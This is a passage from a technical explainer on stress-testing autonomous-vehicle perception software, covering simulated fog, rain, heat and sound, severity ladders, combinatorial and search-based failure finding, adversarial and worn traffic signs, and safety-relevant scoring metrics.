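Suppose a pedestrian wears a coat with a brightness of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The wall just behind her has a brightness of 0.4, and the fog 0.8. At 25 metres, the coat's value becomes 0.1 × 0.22 + 0.8 × 0.78, or about 0.65, and the wall's becomes about 0.71. The difference between them shrinks from 0.3 to less than 0.07. At 50 metres it is 0.015, or about four steps in an ordinary image with 256 levels of brightness.

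Because *t* depends on *d*, the program needs a distance for every pixel. Without these distances, fog would hide a car 5 metres away as much as one 50 metres away. A driving simulator already has them, but a recording may have only scattered lidar points and none for the sky. Mohamed and Huang tried a program that fills the gaps between lidar points, but it placed parts of the sky only 40 to 50 metres away. With a visibility of 150 metres, more than a third of the clear sky's contrast would then show through the fog.

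They switched to a neural network that estimates distance from the image alone. It correctly placed the sky kilometres away but was less accurate nearby, with a typical error of 3.9 metres, compared with 1.9 metres for the previous method. Such errors change how difficult the test is. At 50 metres' visibility, if the network places a pedestrian at 29 metres when she is really at 25, she keeps about 18 percent of her contrast instead of 22 percent.

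The equation also assumes that the fog is equally thick everywhere, but real fog drifts in patches. It usually gives the fog one brightness across the whole image, which suits daylight but not night, when headlights light up the fog ahead and street lamps have halos. Mohamed and Huang took their range of brightness from more than 2,000 photographs of real daytime fog.

Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, applied the equation to scenes from the simulator CARLA. They trained a vehicle detector on clear images, then tested it in clear air and at three levels of fog:

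| Visibility | mAP | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.692 | 0.808 | 0.623 |
| About 165 m | 0.561 | 0.818 | 0.558 |
| About 100 m | 0.459 | 0.775 | 0.440 |
| About 50 m | 0.272 | 0.689 | 0.253 |

Recall fell much further than precision, so the fog mainly made the detector miss vehicles rather than report false ones. Training a detector on the simulated fog brought the mAP at 50 metres back up to 0.647. This improvement may partly reflect adaptation to the simulation, and Panwar and colleagues advise checking any such result against real fog.

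### Rain and dirt on the lens

Testers usually specify rain in millimetres per hour, but the same amount can fall as many small drops or fewer large ones, and the two scatter light differently. Aust and colleagues therefore simulated individual drops for lidar and radar. Their program chooses drop sizes from a known distribution, such as one measured in a large Japanese rain facility, and gives the drops realistic falling speeds. When a simulated ray hits a drop, the program calculates how much of the signal the drop blocks and how much it sends back.

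A water drop on the lens bends and blurs the light in one part of the image. The drop stays in place while the scene moves past, until it runs down the glass or a wiper removes it, so the program should not place new drops at random in every frame. Mud can usefully be measured by the share of the lens it covers. A thin film of dust or road salt needs a different model because it lowers contrast across the image and makes glare worse.

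Fursa, Fandi and colleagues (2021), in *Worsening Perception*, added water drops and fading light to the camera images of an autonomous racing car. The program took less than 8 milliseconds, so it could run while the car was driving. They aimed to reproduce the loss of detection performance in bad weather, not to make the images look realistic. This approach is sensible for testing a planner but gives weaker evidence about perception, because drops that have the right effect on one traffic-cone detector may have the wrong effect on another.

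Adding drops to a recording made in dry weather also leaves out other features of wet driving, including reflections on the road, spray from other vehicles and the wipers.

### Temperature

Even in complete darkness, heat releases electrons in an image sensor. This is called dark current, and it builds up during the exposure. The camera simulator in *DiffPhysCam* (2025) calculates it as

average signal = signal from light + dark-current rate × exposure time

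and then adds random noise. To simulate heat, a tester has to raise the dark-current rate, which grows roughly exponentially with temperature. Engineers describe this growth by the number of degrees it takes for the rate to double. The interval varies between sensors, so testers should take it from the datasheet or measure it.

Suppose a sensor's dark current doubles every 8 °C and is 10 electrons per second in each pixel at 25 °C. At 65 °C it has doubled five times, to 320 electrons per second. A 20-millisecond exposure then collects 6.4 of these electrons on average, compared with 0.2 at 25 °C. The camera can subtract the average but not the random variation, which is about 2.5 electrons. By day, when a pixel collects thousands of electrons, this variation makes no practical difference. If a pedestrian at night produces only 10 electrons per pixel, it raises the noise from about 3.2 to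 4 electrons, before readout noise. A heat test that uses only daytime images could easily miss this extra noise.

*Physics-Guided Rectified Flow for Low-light RAW Image Enhancement* (2025) describes how to measure this noise from long exposures taken in the dark. Repeating these measurements at several temperatures would supply the values for a heat test. The relevant temperature is the sensor's, because a camera behind a sunlit windscreen can be much hotter than the air outside.

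Some pixels, called hot pixels, have an unusually high dark current and appear as bright dots. They stay in the same places, so the program should choose their positions once for each simulated camera. If it chose new positions for every frame, software that averages several frames could remove dots that it would not remove from a real camera's images.

Heat also expands the lens and its mount, which can blur the image or turn the camera slightly. A rotation of 0.2 degrees shifts the apparent position of an object 50 metres away by about 17 centimetres. Testers can simulate how such a shift affects perception, but they have to measure the real camera to find out how far it turns at a given temperature.

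Finally, an overheated processor may throttle (slow down to cool itself). Detections then arrive later, and the system may drop frames. Testers can add this delay to a software test, but they must run the production computer in a heated chamber to find out when throttling starts and how severe it is.

### Sound

Sound matters directly to sensors that listen. A vehicle may have microphones to detect sirens, for example, and many cars have ultrasonic parking sensors.

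Microphone tests are fairly easy to build because sounds add together. A tester can record a siren and traffic separately, then mix them at any signal-to-noise ratio, measured in decibels. At 0 decibels the siren and the traffic have equal power, and at −10 decibels the traffic has ten times as much. A simple mix leaves out echoes from buildings, wind noise and the distortion caused by sounds too loud for the microphone.

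An ultrasonic sensor sends out a pulse and measures the time until the echo returns. ISO lists air temperature, humidity and pressure among the conditions that affect the echo, along with the object's material and shape. Temperature changes the speed of sound, which is about 343 metres per second at 20 °C and 325 at −10 °C. At −10 °C, an echo from a wall 2 metres away takes about 12.3 milliseconds. Software that assumes 343 metres per second would put the wall at 2.11 metres, 11 centimetres too far away.

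Background noise can hide an ultrasonic sensor's echo or produce a false one. Only noise at frequencies the sensor can receive matters, so an ordinary decibel reading of street noise is a poor guide to its effect. According to ISO, ultrasonic systems tend to need several echoes before they report an object. Noise may therefore delay a detection without preventing it, and the test has to include this requirement to show the delay.

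Sound affects a camera only through vibration. A shaking mount can blur the image, and if the camera reads its pixels row by row, straight lines may appear bent. Motion sensors can be more sensitive because strong sound can shake their tiny moving parts enough to produce false readings. Testers can add recorded vibration to the virtual camera's position and false movement to the motion sensor's output. They should measure the vibration as acceleration at the mount, since the sound level in the surrounding air does not show how much vibration reaches the sensor.

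An attacker could use sound to hide echoes, create false ones or disturb a motion sensor. A virtual test can reproduce these faults and show whether the rest of the system detects them. Controlled tests on the hardware are needed to show whether a particular sound would cause them in a particular sensor.

### Applying one stress to every sensor

Many vehicles combine several sensors. If a tester adds fog to the camera images but not to the lidar data, the lidar can detect pedestrians that it would have missed in real fog, and the system may pass a test it should fail. The system could also fail a test it should pass if the camera and lidar data show very different amounts of fog and the software classifies one of the sensors as broken.

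Mohamed and Huang avoid this by setting one visibility for both sensors. Fog still affects the lidar more, because lidar light crosses the fog twice. The fraction of light that gets through is exp(−2*βd*), so with a visibility of 50 metres, an object 25 metres away returns only 5 percent of the light it would return in clear air. The camera receives 22 percent of the object's contrast at that distance.

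The droplets also reflect some laser light straight back. For each lidar point, the program compares this reflection with the weakened return from the real object and keeps the stronger one. If the fog's reflection is stronger, the point moves closer to the sensor and becomes a false detection. In the thickest fog in *FogDrive*, lidar returned almost nothing from beyond about 36 metres.

Panwar and colleagues left their radar data unchanged when simulating fog, because fog droplets measure only about 0.001 to 0.04 millimetres and barely affect radar waves, which are about 4 millimetres long. Adding radar to a detector that used camera and lidar raised its mAP by only about 0.01 at every fog level, and the gain was no larger in thick fog. A real radar may help more, because the simulated one faced only forwards and did not record how strongly each object reflected its signal.

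Consistency therefore means using the same conditions for every sensor, then calculating a separate effect for each:

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Less light and relatively more noise | Little direct effect | None |
| Low sun | Glare and saturation | More background light in the receiver | None |
| Fog | Lower contrast | Weaker returns and false points near the sensor | Almost none |
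| Rain | Lower contrast and drops on the lens | Weaker returns and reflections from drops | Weaker returns and reflections from drops |

Lidar can also have glare. *Ghosts in the Point Clouds* (2026) describes how laser light reflected and scattered inside the sensor can create false returns over large parts of its view. These false returns depend on the lidar's optics, so copying the camera's glare into the lidar data would not reproduce them.

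The lack of common weather definitions has made consistent tests harder to build. The UK National Physical Laboratory's *Performance Testing for Sensors in Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found no adequate way to describe or simulate weather consistently across the wavelengths that different sensors use. It also noted that manufacturers' reluctance to share sensor data prevented accurate modelling. Aust and colleagues have since addressed part of the problem. Their program takes one rain rate or visibility chosen by the user and calculates its effects on lidar and radar separately. They also published a shared database of how road surfaces, vehicles and other materials respond to visible light, near-infrared light and radar waves.

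## How do testers make conditions harder until the software fails?

The simplest way to make a test harder is to take one scene, add one stress and raise its severity step by step until the software no longer meets its requirement. Some failures occur only under a particular combination or sequence of stresses. Testers find these failures with planned sets of combinations and with search algorithms.

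### Severity ladders

Testers have to set a performance requirement before they can find the conditions in which the software fails to meet it. Suppose a manufacturer requires its detector to find at least half of all vehicles, a recall of 0.5. In Panwar and colleagues' simulated fog, recall fell below 0.5 at a visibility somewhere between about 165 and 100 metres. Testing more visibilities in this range would locate that point more precisely.

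Older benchmarks, such as the one Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019, apply each image corruption at a few fixed levels. Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, instead climb a fine ladder for every image and record where the model first fails:

first failure coefficient = the smallest *i* for which *M*(*φ*(*x*, *i*)) differs from *M*(*x*)

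Here *x* is the original image, *φ*(*x*, *i*) is the same image with the stress applied at severity *i*, which ranges from 0 to 1, and *M* is the model's output. The output counts as different if the object's class changes or its box moves too far. The average over all images is the model's score for that stress.

Researchers tested four detectors on 100 images, 60 of them from dashcams, adding fog, rain, snow, shadow, sun flare, brightening and darkening in steps of 2.5 percent. Faster R-CNN, an older and slower type of detector, scored 71.9 percent on average. Two versions of the popular YOLO detector scored 43.0 and 43.5 percent, and Detectron2 scored 39.6 percent. The newer YOLO did slightly better than the older one in five of the seven conditions but worse in snow and shadow.

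The average fog level at which a detector first fails is a poor safety limit. Pettersen and Zhu interpret Faster R-CNN's average of 70 percent as the level above which one can expect it to fail, but a detector with that average can still fail on many images at much lower levels. A detector that fails on every image at 60 percent has the same average as one that fails on half of them at 20 percent and the rest at 100 percent, yet the second is far more dangerous in light fog. Detectron2's first failures in fog had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. A tester who wants a safety limit should look at the earliest failures, for example the level at which one image in a hundred has failed. Estimating that level takes far more than 100 images.

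The definition also leaves out some failures. It compares the model's output with its own output on the clear image, so a pedestrian the model missed from the start never counts as a failure. The experiment also tracked only the best-recognised object in each image. If that object is a large car nearby, the model could lose a distant cyclist much earlier without affecting the score.

Raising severity in steps can also reveal faults in the simulated conditions. In snow, the confidence of all four detectors dropped sharply between 0 and 2.5 percent severity and then gradually recovered, a pattern real snow would be unlikely to cause. In rain, confidence dropped abruptly at about 40 and 60 percent severity. Pettersen and Zhu attribute these sudden drops to the program that drew the weather. The program's severity percentages also lack physical units.

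Testing 40 difficulty levels one at a time, from easiest to hardest, takes up to 40 runs per image. A binary search starts in the middle and discards half of the remaining range after each run, so it needs only about six. But it works only if a detector that fails at one level also fails at every higher level, and Pettersen and Zhu say it is unclear whether detectors behave this way.

Complete driving systems do not always fail more often as conditions get harder. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes simulated cars that failed in cases that were not among the most critical. Failures were most frequent where the software switched from a cautious policy to making progress. A tester who tried only the hardest cases would miss some of these failures, so running a few easier levels is worthwhile even after finding a limit.

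### The same stress on different systems

In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) compared 32 kinds of image change, including noise, blur, weather and altered colours. To set the severity levels, they increased each change until they could no longer understand the scene, took the level just before that as the maximum, and divided the range into five equal steps. This keeps images that people can't interpret out of the test, but it makes the scale depend on human eyesight.

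They tested two neural networks. SegFormer labels every pixel of an image, and they ran it on synthetic street scenes. DAVE-2 turns camera images directly into steering and throttle commands, and they trained and tested it in two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. In each simulator, it drove ten roads at each of the five severity levels, for a total of 50 runs per change. The table gives some of the results, averaged over the five levels. Overlap is the area that the predicted and true labels share, divided by the total area they cover.

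| Image change | SegFormer: overlap with the truth | DAVE-2 in Udacity: runs completed | DAVE-2 in Donkey Car: runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Changed contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| Random black and white pixels | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |

Snow hardly affected SegFormer, but DAVE-2 failed 70 percent of its runs with snow in Udacity. Random pixels did the most damage to SegFormer's labels but almost none to DAVE-2's driving. Even the same network design had different weaknesses in the two simulators. Testers therefore have to run the severity ladders on their own system rather than rely on another study's list of the worst stresses.

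Testers also have to repeat the tests after retraining, because retraining can improve a model in some conditions and make it worse in others. When Lambertenghi and colleagues trained DAVE-2 further on altered images, its success rate rose from 5 to 85 percent in Udacity's darkest weather and from 14 to 57 percent in fog. Pettersen and Zhu tested a racing team's traffic-cone detector before and after training it on simulated bad weather. Its average score over the seven conditions rose from 83.9 to 89.6 percent, but its score in snow fell from 72.4 to below 70 percent.

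### Combinations of stresses

Raising one stress at a time does not show the effects of several stresses combined. Five stresses at five levels each give 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations. At one minute per run, testing them all would take a little over two days for a single scene, and a campaign may have thousands of scenes.

Pairwise testing covers every pair of levels from different stresses at least once. Five stresses with five levels each form ten pairs of stresses, and each pair has 25 combinations of levels, so there are 250 combinations to cover. Each run sets all five stresses at once, so it covers ten combinations. Testers therefore need at least 25 runs, and in this case 25 are enough.

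Testers can combine five stresses, each with levels numbered 0 to 4, so that every pair of levels from any two stresses occurs in exactly one run. They run every combination of levels *a* and *b* for the first two stresses. The levels of the other three are *a* + *b*, *a* + 2*b* and *a* + 3*b*, subtracting 5 until the result is 4 or less. For example, if darkness is at level 3 and fog at level 4, then lens dirt is at 2, sensor heat at 1 and vibration at 0. Each pair occurs only once because the levels of any two stresses determine *a* and *b*, and therefore the whole run.

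Pairwise testing avoids more tests as the number of stresses grows. *Combinatorial Testing* gives the example of 20 factors with five levels each, which have about 95 trillion combinations but need as few as 45 pairwise tests. According to NIST, the US standards institute, the number of tests grows only logarithmically with the number of factors, but steeply with the number of levels. NIST recommends fewer than about ten levels per factor, so testers have to make a 40-step severity scale coarser before using it in a pairwise plan.

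The evidence for testing pairs of factors comes from ordinary software. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that most failures depend on one or two factors, progressively fewer on three or more, and none on more than six. LogiGear Magazine's *combinatorial software testing* reports that in a web server, a single value caused about 40 percent of failures, pairs caused another 30 percent, and three or fewer factors accounted for almost 90 percent.

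Neural networks probably don't follow the same pattern. An ordinary program may contain a faulty rule that applies only when two exact conditions are true, whereas stresses on a camera can add up gradually. Suppose a detector needs 10 percent of a pedestrian's original contrast, and fog, dirt and glare each reduce contrast to 45 percent of what it was. Any two of them leave about 20 percent, so the detector can still find her, but all three leave about 9 percent and it misses her. The 25 runs above would cover only a fifth of the three-way combinations. Covering them all takes 125 runs, which is still only 4 percent of the full 3,125.

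A severe stress can also hide the effects of the others. If the thickest fog alone blinds the camera, all five runs with that fog will fail, and testers will learn nothing from them about darkness or dirt. Testers can avoid this by running the ladders first and keeping each stress below the level that causes failure on its own. If a combined run then fails, they can remove one stress at a time to find out which ones mattered.

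Some combinations of conditions cannot occur, such as bright sun at midnight. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) proposes grouping related factors, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, then defining dependencies and constraints before choosing levels. If testers instead deleted impossible runs afterwards, they would also lose the possible pairs in those runs. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds cases at the boundaries of the operational design domain to the two-way or three-way combinations.

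These plans count the conditions testers set, but very different conditions may lead to the same uneventful drive. *WM-Cov* (2026) therefore also counts what happened in the runs, including pairs such as a type of behaviour and a type of failure.

### Searching for failures

A search algorithm chooses a set of conditions, runs the test, scores how close the software came to failing, and uses the results so far to choose the next set.

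The score needs to show how close the software came to failing, not just whether it passed. If one simulated car stops 0.4 metres from a pedestrian and another stops 10 metres away, both pass, but the conditions in the first run are a better place to look for a failure. In an open-loop test, the score could be the model's confidence that the pedestrian is there, or her distance when the model first detects her. A badly chosen score wastes the search. *MoDitector* (2025) gives the example of a car that fails to detect a distant vehicle, where the error has no effect on the car's path. An algorithm that scored only missed objects could fill its results with such cases.

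Random sampling does not use the score. Its runs are independent, so many computers can share the work. If the conditions come from a realistic distribution, the fraction of runs that fail estimates the failure rate in that simulation. But rare failures take a very long time to find. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) simulated two cars at an intersection, with random errors in one car's measurements of the other. For one direction of approach, they needed 707 million runs to find 1,028 collisions, or about 690,000 runs per collision.

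Bayesian optimisation suits tests that are slow and have only a few adjustable conditions. After each run, the algorithm updates a statistical model that predicts the score under untried conditions and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It then chooses conditions that are likely to come closer to failure than any so far. Molina-Markham, Ionescu and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Automated Driving Planner Robustness against Adversarial Influence*, used this method to search for altered stop signs that would defeat a protection system. They varied the strength of the printed pattern, the sign's height and three of its angles. Each simulation took about an hour, and 150 iterations produced no sign that defeated the protection. This shows that the protection is hard to defeat with that method and number of iterations, but another search might still succeed.

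Evolutionary search keeps a collection of test cases, discards those with the safest scores, and creates new cases by changing or combining the rest. It can handle many conditions and needs no statistical model of the score, but it often takes many runs. Fuzzers, which make repeated random changes to their inputs, work in a similar way. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) reports that AV-Fuzzer, a fuzzer for driving software, found an average of 50 failures in 1,000 simulations.

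Naziri and Stocco start from simulations that ended safely. Their program, Foresee, finds moments when another road user came close to the car or nearly crossed its path. It cuts out a short section around each moment and reruns it with small changes, such as a different vehicle model or steering angle. Foresee found 128.7 percent more failures than a version that picked the moments at random, and found them 2.49 times faster. These tests changed the traffic, not the sensor data, but the same approach could work for stresses such as fog. For example, testers could take a run in which the car detected a pedestrian just in time and repeat it in slightly thicker fog.

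Reinforcement learning is useful when the order and timing of disturbances matter. For example, a tracker may keep working when a car is missing from one lidar scan but fail if the car disappears just as it starts to turn. An algorithm called the agent chooses a disturbance at each moment, receives a reward, and gradually learns which sequences lead to failure. Testers don't need this method to choose a single fog setting for a whole run.

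### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to look for the likeliest sequence of disturbances that causes a failure. Researchers published it in 2015 as a test for aircraft collision-avoidance systems. Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022), in *How Do We Fail?*, adapted it to lidar perception. Their version works as follows:

1. The state is what the perception software currently estimates about the surrounding vehicles and where they will go.
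2. The agent chooses a disturbance by picking a seed, a number that fixes the output of a random-number generator. The simulator uses the seed to alter the next lidar scan, for example with a random pattern of raindrops. The same seeds always produce the same disturbances, so testers can replay any failure.
3. The simulator calculates the likelihood of that disturbance. In a simple example, each of the *m* lidar points on a car has a 10 percent chance of disappearing. The likelihood of a pattern that removes *n* points is 0.1*ⁿ* × 0.9*ᵐ*⁻*ⁿ*, so each extra missing point makes the pattern nine times less likely.
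4. At each step before a failure, the reward is the logarithm of the likelihood. A failure ends the run with no penalty, while reaching the end of the recording without one brings a large penalty. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying likelihoods, so the highest total reward belongs to the likeliest sequence that causes a failure.
5. A tree search tries out sequences of seeds. Each branch of the tree is a possible next seed. The program follows some branches to the end, passes their rewards back up the tree, and spends more of its later runs on the branches that did well.

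The method treats the software as a black box, so testers don't need access to its internal design. They do need a believable estimate of how likely each disturbance is. The method also assumes that disturbances at different steps are independent. This is more reasonable for raindrops than for mud, because mud that covers part of a sensor in one scan will still be there in the next.

Delecki and colleagues first tried a simple example with one turning car. The search found a failure that needed only 15 missing points, all in the third scan. Without them, the detector got the car's direction wrong by almost 180 degrees, and the software predicted that the car would drive the opposite way.

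They then added simulated rain to 123 clear-weather recordings from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. The system they tested had a detector, a tracker and a program that predicts where each vehicle will go. It failed if the tracker lost a vehicle or misplaced it by more than 2 metres, or if even the best of the five most likely predictions was wrong by more than 15 metres.

The two baselines were random search and Iterative Salience Occlusion (ISO). Random search used the same rain simulation and the same number of tries, up to 2,000 per recording. ISO is an attack that uses the detector's internal workings to find and remove the lidar points that affect its output most.

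| Search | Rain, in mm per hour | Recordings with a failure | Points removed from the affected vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO | None | 69.1% | 8.1% |
| Random | 20 to 40 | 25.1% | 0.047% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 20 to 40 | 51.2% | 0.041% |
| Random | 5 to 15 | 22.1% | 0.031% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 5 to 15 | 31.7% | 0.027% |

In heavy rain, adaptive stress testing found failures in twice as many recordings as random search, but its advantage was smaller in lighter rain. ISO found the most failures, but Delecki and colleagues consider its point removals unlikely in the real world. The simulated rain moved or removed about 4 percent of all points in the scan but removed very few from the affected vehicles, so false reflections and distance errors probably mattered more than missing points.

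All the failures in the table were tracking failures. When the researchers counted only wrong predictions, adaptive stress testing found them in 29.3 percent of the recordings, random search in 21.9 percent, and ISO in none. In one case, the car with the lidar was waiting at a traffic light while a vehicle to its left accelerated straight ahead. The rain made this vehicle seem to be turning into the car's lane, which could have caused unnecessary hard braking. The test was open-loop, so it does not show whether the car would have braked.

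The search took an average of 90 minutes per recording, compared with 60 for random search and 200 for ISO. As in any adversarial search, the share of recordings with a failure does not measure how often the software would fail on the road.

### The worst, the likeliest and a varied set of failures

Testers search for the worst failure to learn how badly the software can perform within stated limits. They need the limits because the worst conditions for a camera would otherwise simply be total darkness. A search within limits can help them check a claim about the operational design domain, such as that the car always detects an adult at 40 metres if visibility is at least 100 metres. A single counterexample disproves the claim, but finding none only supports it.

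The most likely failure is useful for deciding what to fix first, but in adaptive stress testing this means the single most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. Suppose a car has 200 lidar points and each has a 10 percent chance of disappearing. The most likely single pattern has no points missing, because each point is more likely to remain than disappear. Yet about 20 will usually be missing, because there are a vast number of ways to lose 20 points and only one way to lose none. Likewise, the most likely failing sequence may not resemble a typical failure, and many similar sequences, each slightly less likely, may together be a much bigger risk.

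A varied set of failures shows the range of weaknesses in the software, which helps engineers fix them and helps testers choose cases for the track. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) argues that optimisation methods tend to settle on one kind of failure and miss the rest. It instead uses a diffusion model, a type of AI often used to generate images, to produce many different disturbance sequences.

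Wang and colleagues developed this approach further for their simulated intersection. Their diffusion model generates sequences of measurement errors, and a simulator calculates how close the two cars come with each one. The program then trains the model on the sequences that brought the cars closest together, and repeats this until the gap stops shrinking. They compared its coverage with that of the cross-entropy method, an older search that gradually shifts a bell-shaped distribution towards failures. Coverage measures, from 0 to 1, how much of the variety in collisions found by random sampling each method reproduced.

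| Other car comes from | Collisions per million random runs | Collisions, diffusion model | Collisions, cross-entropy | Coverage, diffusion model | Coverage, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1.45 | 21.3% | 0% | 0.80 | None found |
| West | 21.7 | 0.94% | 0.69% | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| East | 92.5 | 1.6% | 1.4% | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| North | 757 | 0.48% | 1.3% | 0.90 | 0.48 |

For the rarest collisions, those with a car from the south, the diffusion model found about 150,000 times as many per run as random sampling, after 16 hours of training. For collisions with a car from the north, it found only about six times as many, after 90 hours of training, so random sampling might have been the better choice. The cross-entropy method found collisions from the north more often than the diffusion model did, so a tester who only counted failures would have preferred it, but those collisions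 covered only about half of the variety.

Like Nascimento and colleagues' intersection tests, Wang and colleagues' experiment did not include a perception model. Wang's team added errors directly to the other car's measured position and speed, and made the errors large enough to produce a workable number of collisions.

### Patches and worn signs

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern designed to make a model misclassify an object. A person may see a stop sign with an odd texture where the model detects a different object or nothing at all. Patches reveal that a model relies on visual details people ignore, a reliance that ordinary accuracy tests may not show.

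Many such patterns work only as digital images. Printing changes their colours, and a moving camera captures them at different sizes and angles, in different light and with some blur. A pattern is more likely to work once printed if its designer allowed for these changes and made it strong, though stronger patterns are easier for people to notice. It must also cause errors for long enough to matter, because a tracker can ignore an error in a single frame.

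Dirt and graffiti can make a model misread a stop sign as a speed limit sign, as Joshi, Koda and Phadke note in *Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025).

In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on 4,529 photographs of damaged and undamaged signs to add realistic cracks, rust, fading and dirt. A search then adjusted the damage until a sign classifier made a mistake. Across eight classifiers, the search succeeded on an average of 91 percent of the signs in one dataset and 93 percent in another. The altered signs also fooled classifiers not used in the search, though less often, with averages of 45 to 64 percent in the first dataset and 28 to 41 percent in the second.

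These rates measure how often the search found damage that fooled the classifier, not how often the classifier misreads ordinary worn signs. Irshad and colleagues also set the maximum amount of damage at a level that gave a success rate of about 98 percent on the test images, and they set no separate limit based on how much damage real signs suffer. The 32 people in their study gave the altered signs an average realism score of 3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.17 for real signs. These scores show that the damage looked plausible, but not that people could still read the signs. If a person could not read a sign either, the classifier's mistake would be much less surprising.

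To test the attack physically, the researchers printed clean and altered "50" speed-limit signs and photographed them with a phone, indoors and outdoors, from several distances and angles. The altered sign still misled the classifier. The test used only one type of sign and still photographs, so it does not show how a moving car tracking the sign over many frames would respond. Retraining a classifier on altered signs helped, but the search still fooled the retrained classifier about half the time in the first dataset.

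Molina-Markham and colleagues also put three printed stop signs from their simulations, with low, average and high scores, in front of a real vehicle in a parking lot at midday. The real scores differed from the simulated ones, but the signs ranked in the same order. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since three signs would fall into the same order by chance one time in six.

Several tools now combine these attacks with ordinary stresses. *METADV* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform, built on CARLA, that offers 23 digital attacks on sensor data and 10 physical ones that change the appearance of objects. Testers can also set the fog, clouds and sun position, and run the tests in software, on hardware or with a whole vehicle. The platform works with five commercial car models, including the Tesla Model 3, and can record the brain activity and eye movements of the people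 in them. The three-page paper contains no test results, so it does not show that the simulated attacks predict what happens on the road.

Ordinary fading, rust and graffiti on signs are part of the environment and belong in a safety test, while patterns designed to deceive the model belong in a security test. The safety test should preferably use photographs of real signs that nobody has selected for their effect on the model. Molina-Markham and colleagues propose judging a protection by how hard it is to defeat, under stated assumptions about what the attacker knows and can change.

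They also warn against using one fixed set of attacks for every product. On some of their altered signs, their protection scored about the same as a dummy system that never raised an alert, so a test set of only those signs would not have distinguished the two. A security test therefore needs a new search for attacks against each protection.

The worn signs that Irshad and colleagues generated fall between the two categories, because the damage looks natural but an algorithm chose it. A safety tester can use them to decide which real signs to test. For example, if rust across one digit makes a classifier misread the number on a generated sign, the tester can look for real signs with similar rust and check whether the classifier misreads those too.

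## When does a perception error count as a safety failure?

In the tests described so far, failure could mean a lost track, a changed label or low recall. None of these necessarily puts anyone in danger. To show that an error is a safety failure, a tester has to establish what the machine needed to perceive and by when, and what it would do without that information.

### Precision, recall and average precision

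After matching detections with real objects, the evaluation program counts the correct detections, the false detections and the missed objects. From these it calculates:

precision = correct detections ÷ (correct detections + false detections)

recall = correct detections ÷ (correct detections + missed objects)

A detector also gives each detection a confidence between 0 and 1, and engineers choose the lowest confidence they will accept. Lowering that limit usually produces more correct detections but also more false ones. Average precision summarises this trade-off in one number, the area under a graph of precision against recall. The mAP scores in the fog tests are the mean of the average precision across object classes.

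Suppose a scene contains three parked cars and a pedestrian, and the tester counts all four as "obstacles". The detector reports five obstacles. In order of confidence, they are correct, correct, false, correct and false. Each correct detection adds 0.25 to recall. Precision is 1 at the first two correct detections and 3/4 at the third, and the detector never finds the fourth object:

average precision = 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0 ≈ 0.69

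The score is 0.69 whether the missing object is a car parked 50 metres away in the next lane or a pedestrian stepping into the road 10 metres ahead. *A LiDAR-based real-time capable 3D Perception System for Automated Driving* (2020) calls this equal treatment misleading. If pedestrians were scored as a separate class, missing this one would lower the score more, but only because she is the only pedestrian in the scene. Missing her on a distant pavement would lower it by the same amount. In a dataset with 10,000 labelled objects, missing her once lowers the overall recall by 0.0001.

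The matching limit also affects the score. With a limit of 2 metres, a pedestrian reported 1.9 metres from her true position counts as found, but one reported 2.1 metres away counts as both a missed object and a false detection. The direction of the error doesn't change the score, but Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) point out in *PEM* that it affects the planner. Overestimating the distance delays braking, while underestimating it can cause needless braking.

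### Scoring errors by their consequences

Some scores take the planner into account. Hoss and colleagues describe one called Planning KL divergence, which measures how much the detector's errors change the path a planner would choose. Using it instead of mAP would have significantly changed the ranking of detectors in a public competition. But planners can differ in how well they handle each type of error, such as false objects or wrong classes, so a score based on one planner may not apply to another.

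Kaul and colleagues avoid choosing a planner by calculating how hard the car would have to brake. For a stationary object in the car's path, their equations reduce to:

required braking = *v*² ÷ (2 × (*R* − *v* × *t*))

where *v* is the car's speed, *R* the distance to the object and *t* the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. At 30 mph (13.4 metres per second), an object 50 metres away requires braking at about 2 m/s², which is gentle. An object 10 metres away requires 15 m/s², well over the 10 m/s² that they take as a car's limit. Before scoring an error, their program checks whether the car and the object could collide at all. This check ignores lane markings, so it may still include some cars parked safely in the next lane.

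The score for a false object is the speed the car would lose, calculated by multiplying the average required braking by the time the object persists. In one recording, a false object stayed roughly 20 metres ahead for 19 seconds. The required braking never exceeded 1.6 m/s², but the car would have lost 7.2 m/s, or about 26 km/h. A score based on single frames would have made this error look minor.

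### A requirement based on stopping distance

Most of the safety standards that Hoss and colleagues reviewed in 2021 left the details of perception tests to the manufacturer. A tester can set these details by starting from a driving task and working out what the detector has to achieve. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Apostol Vassilev and colleagues at NIST do this for a car approaching a stop sign.

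The car has to recognise the sign while it still has room to stop. They calculate that room, in metres, as:

reaction distance = *s* × *r* ÷ 3.6

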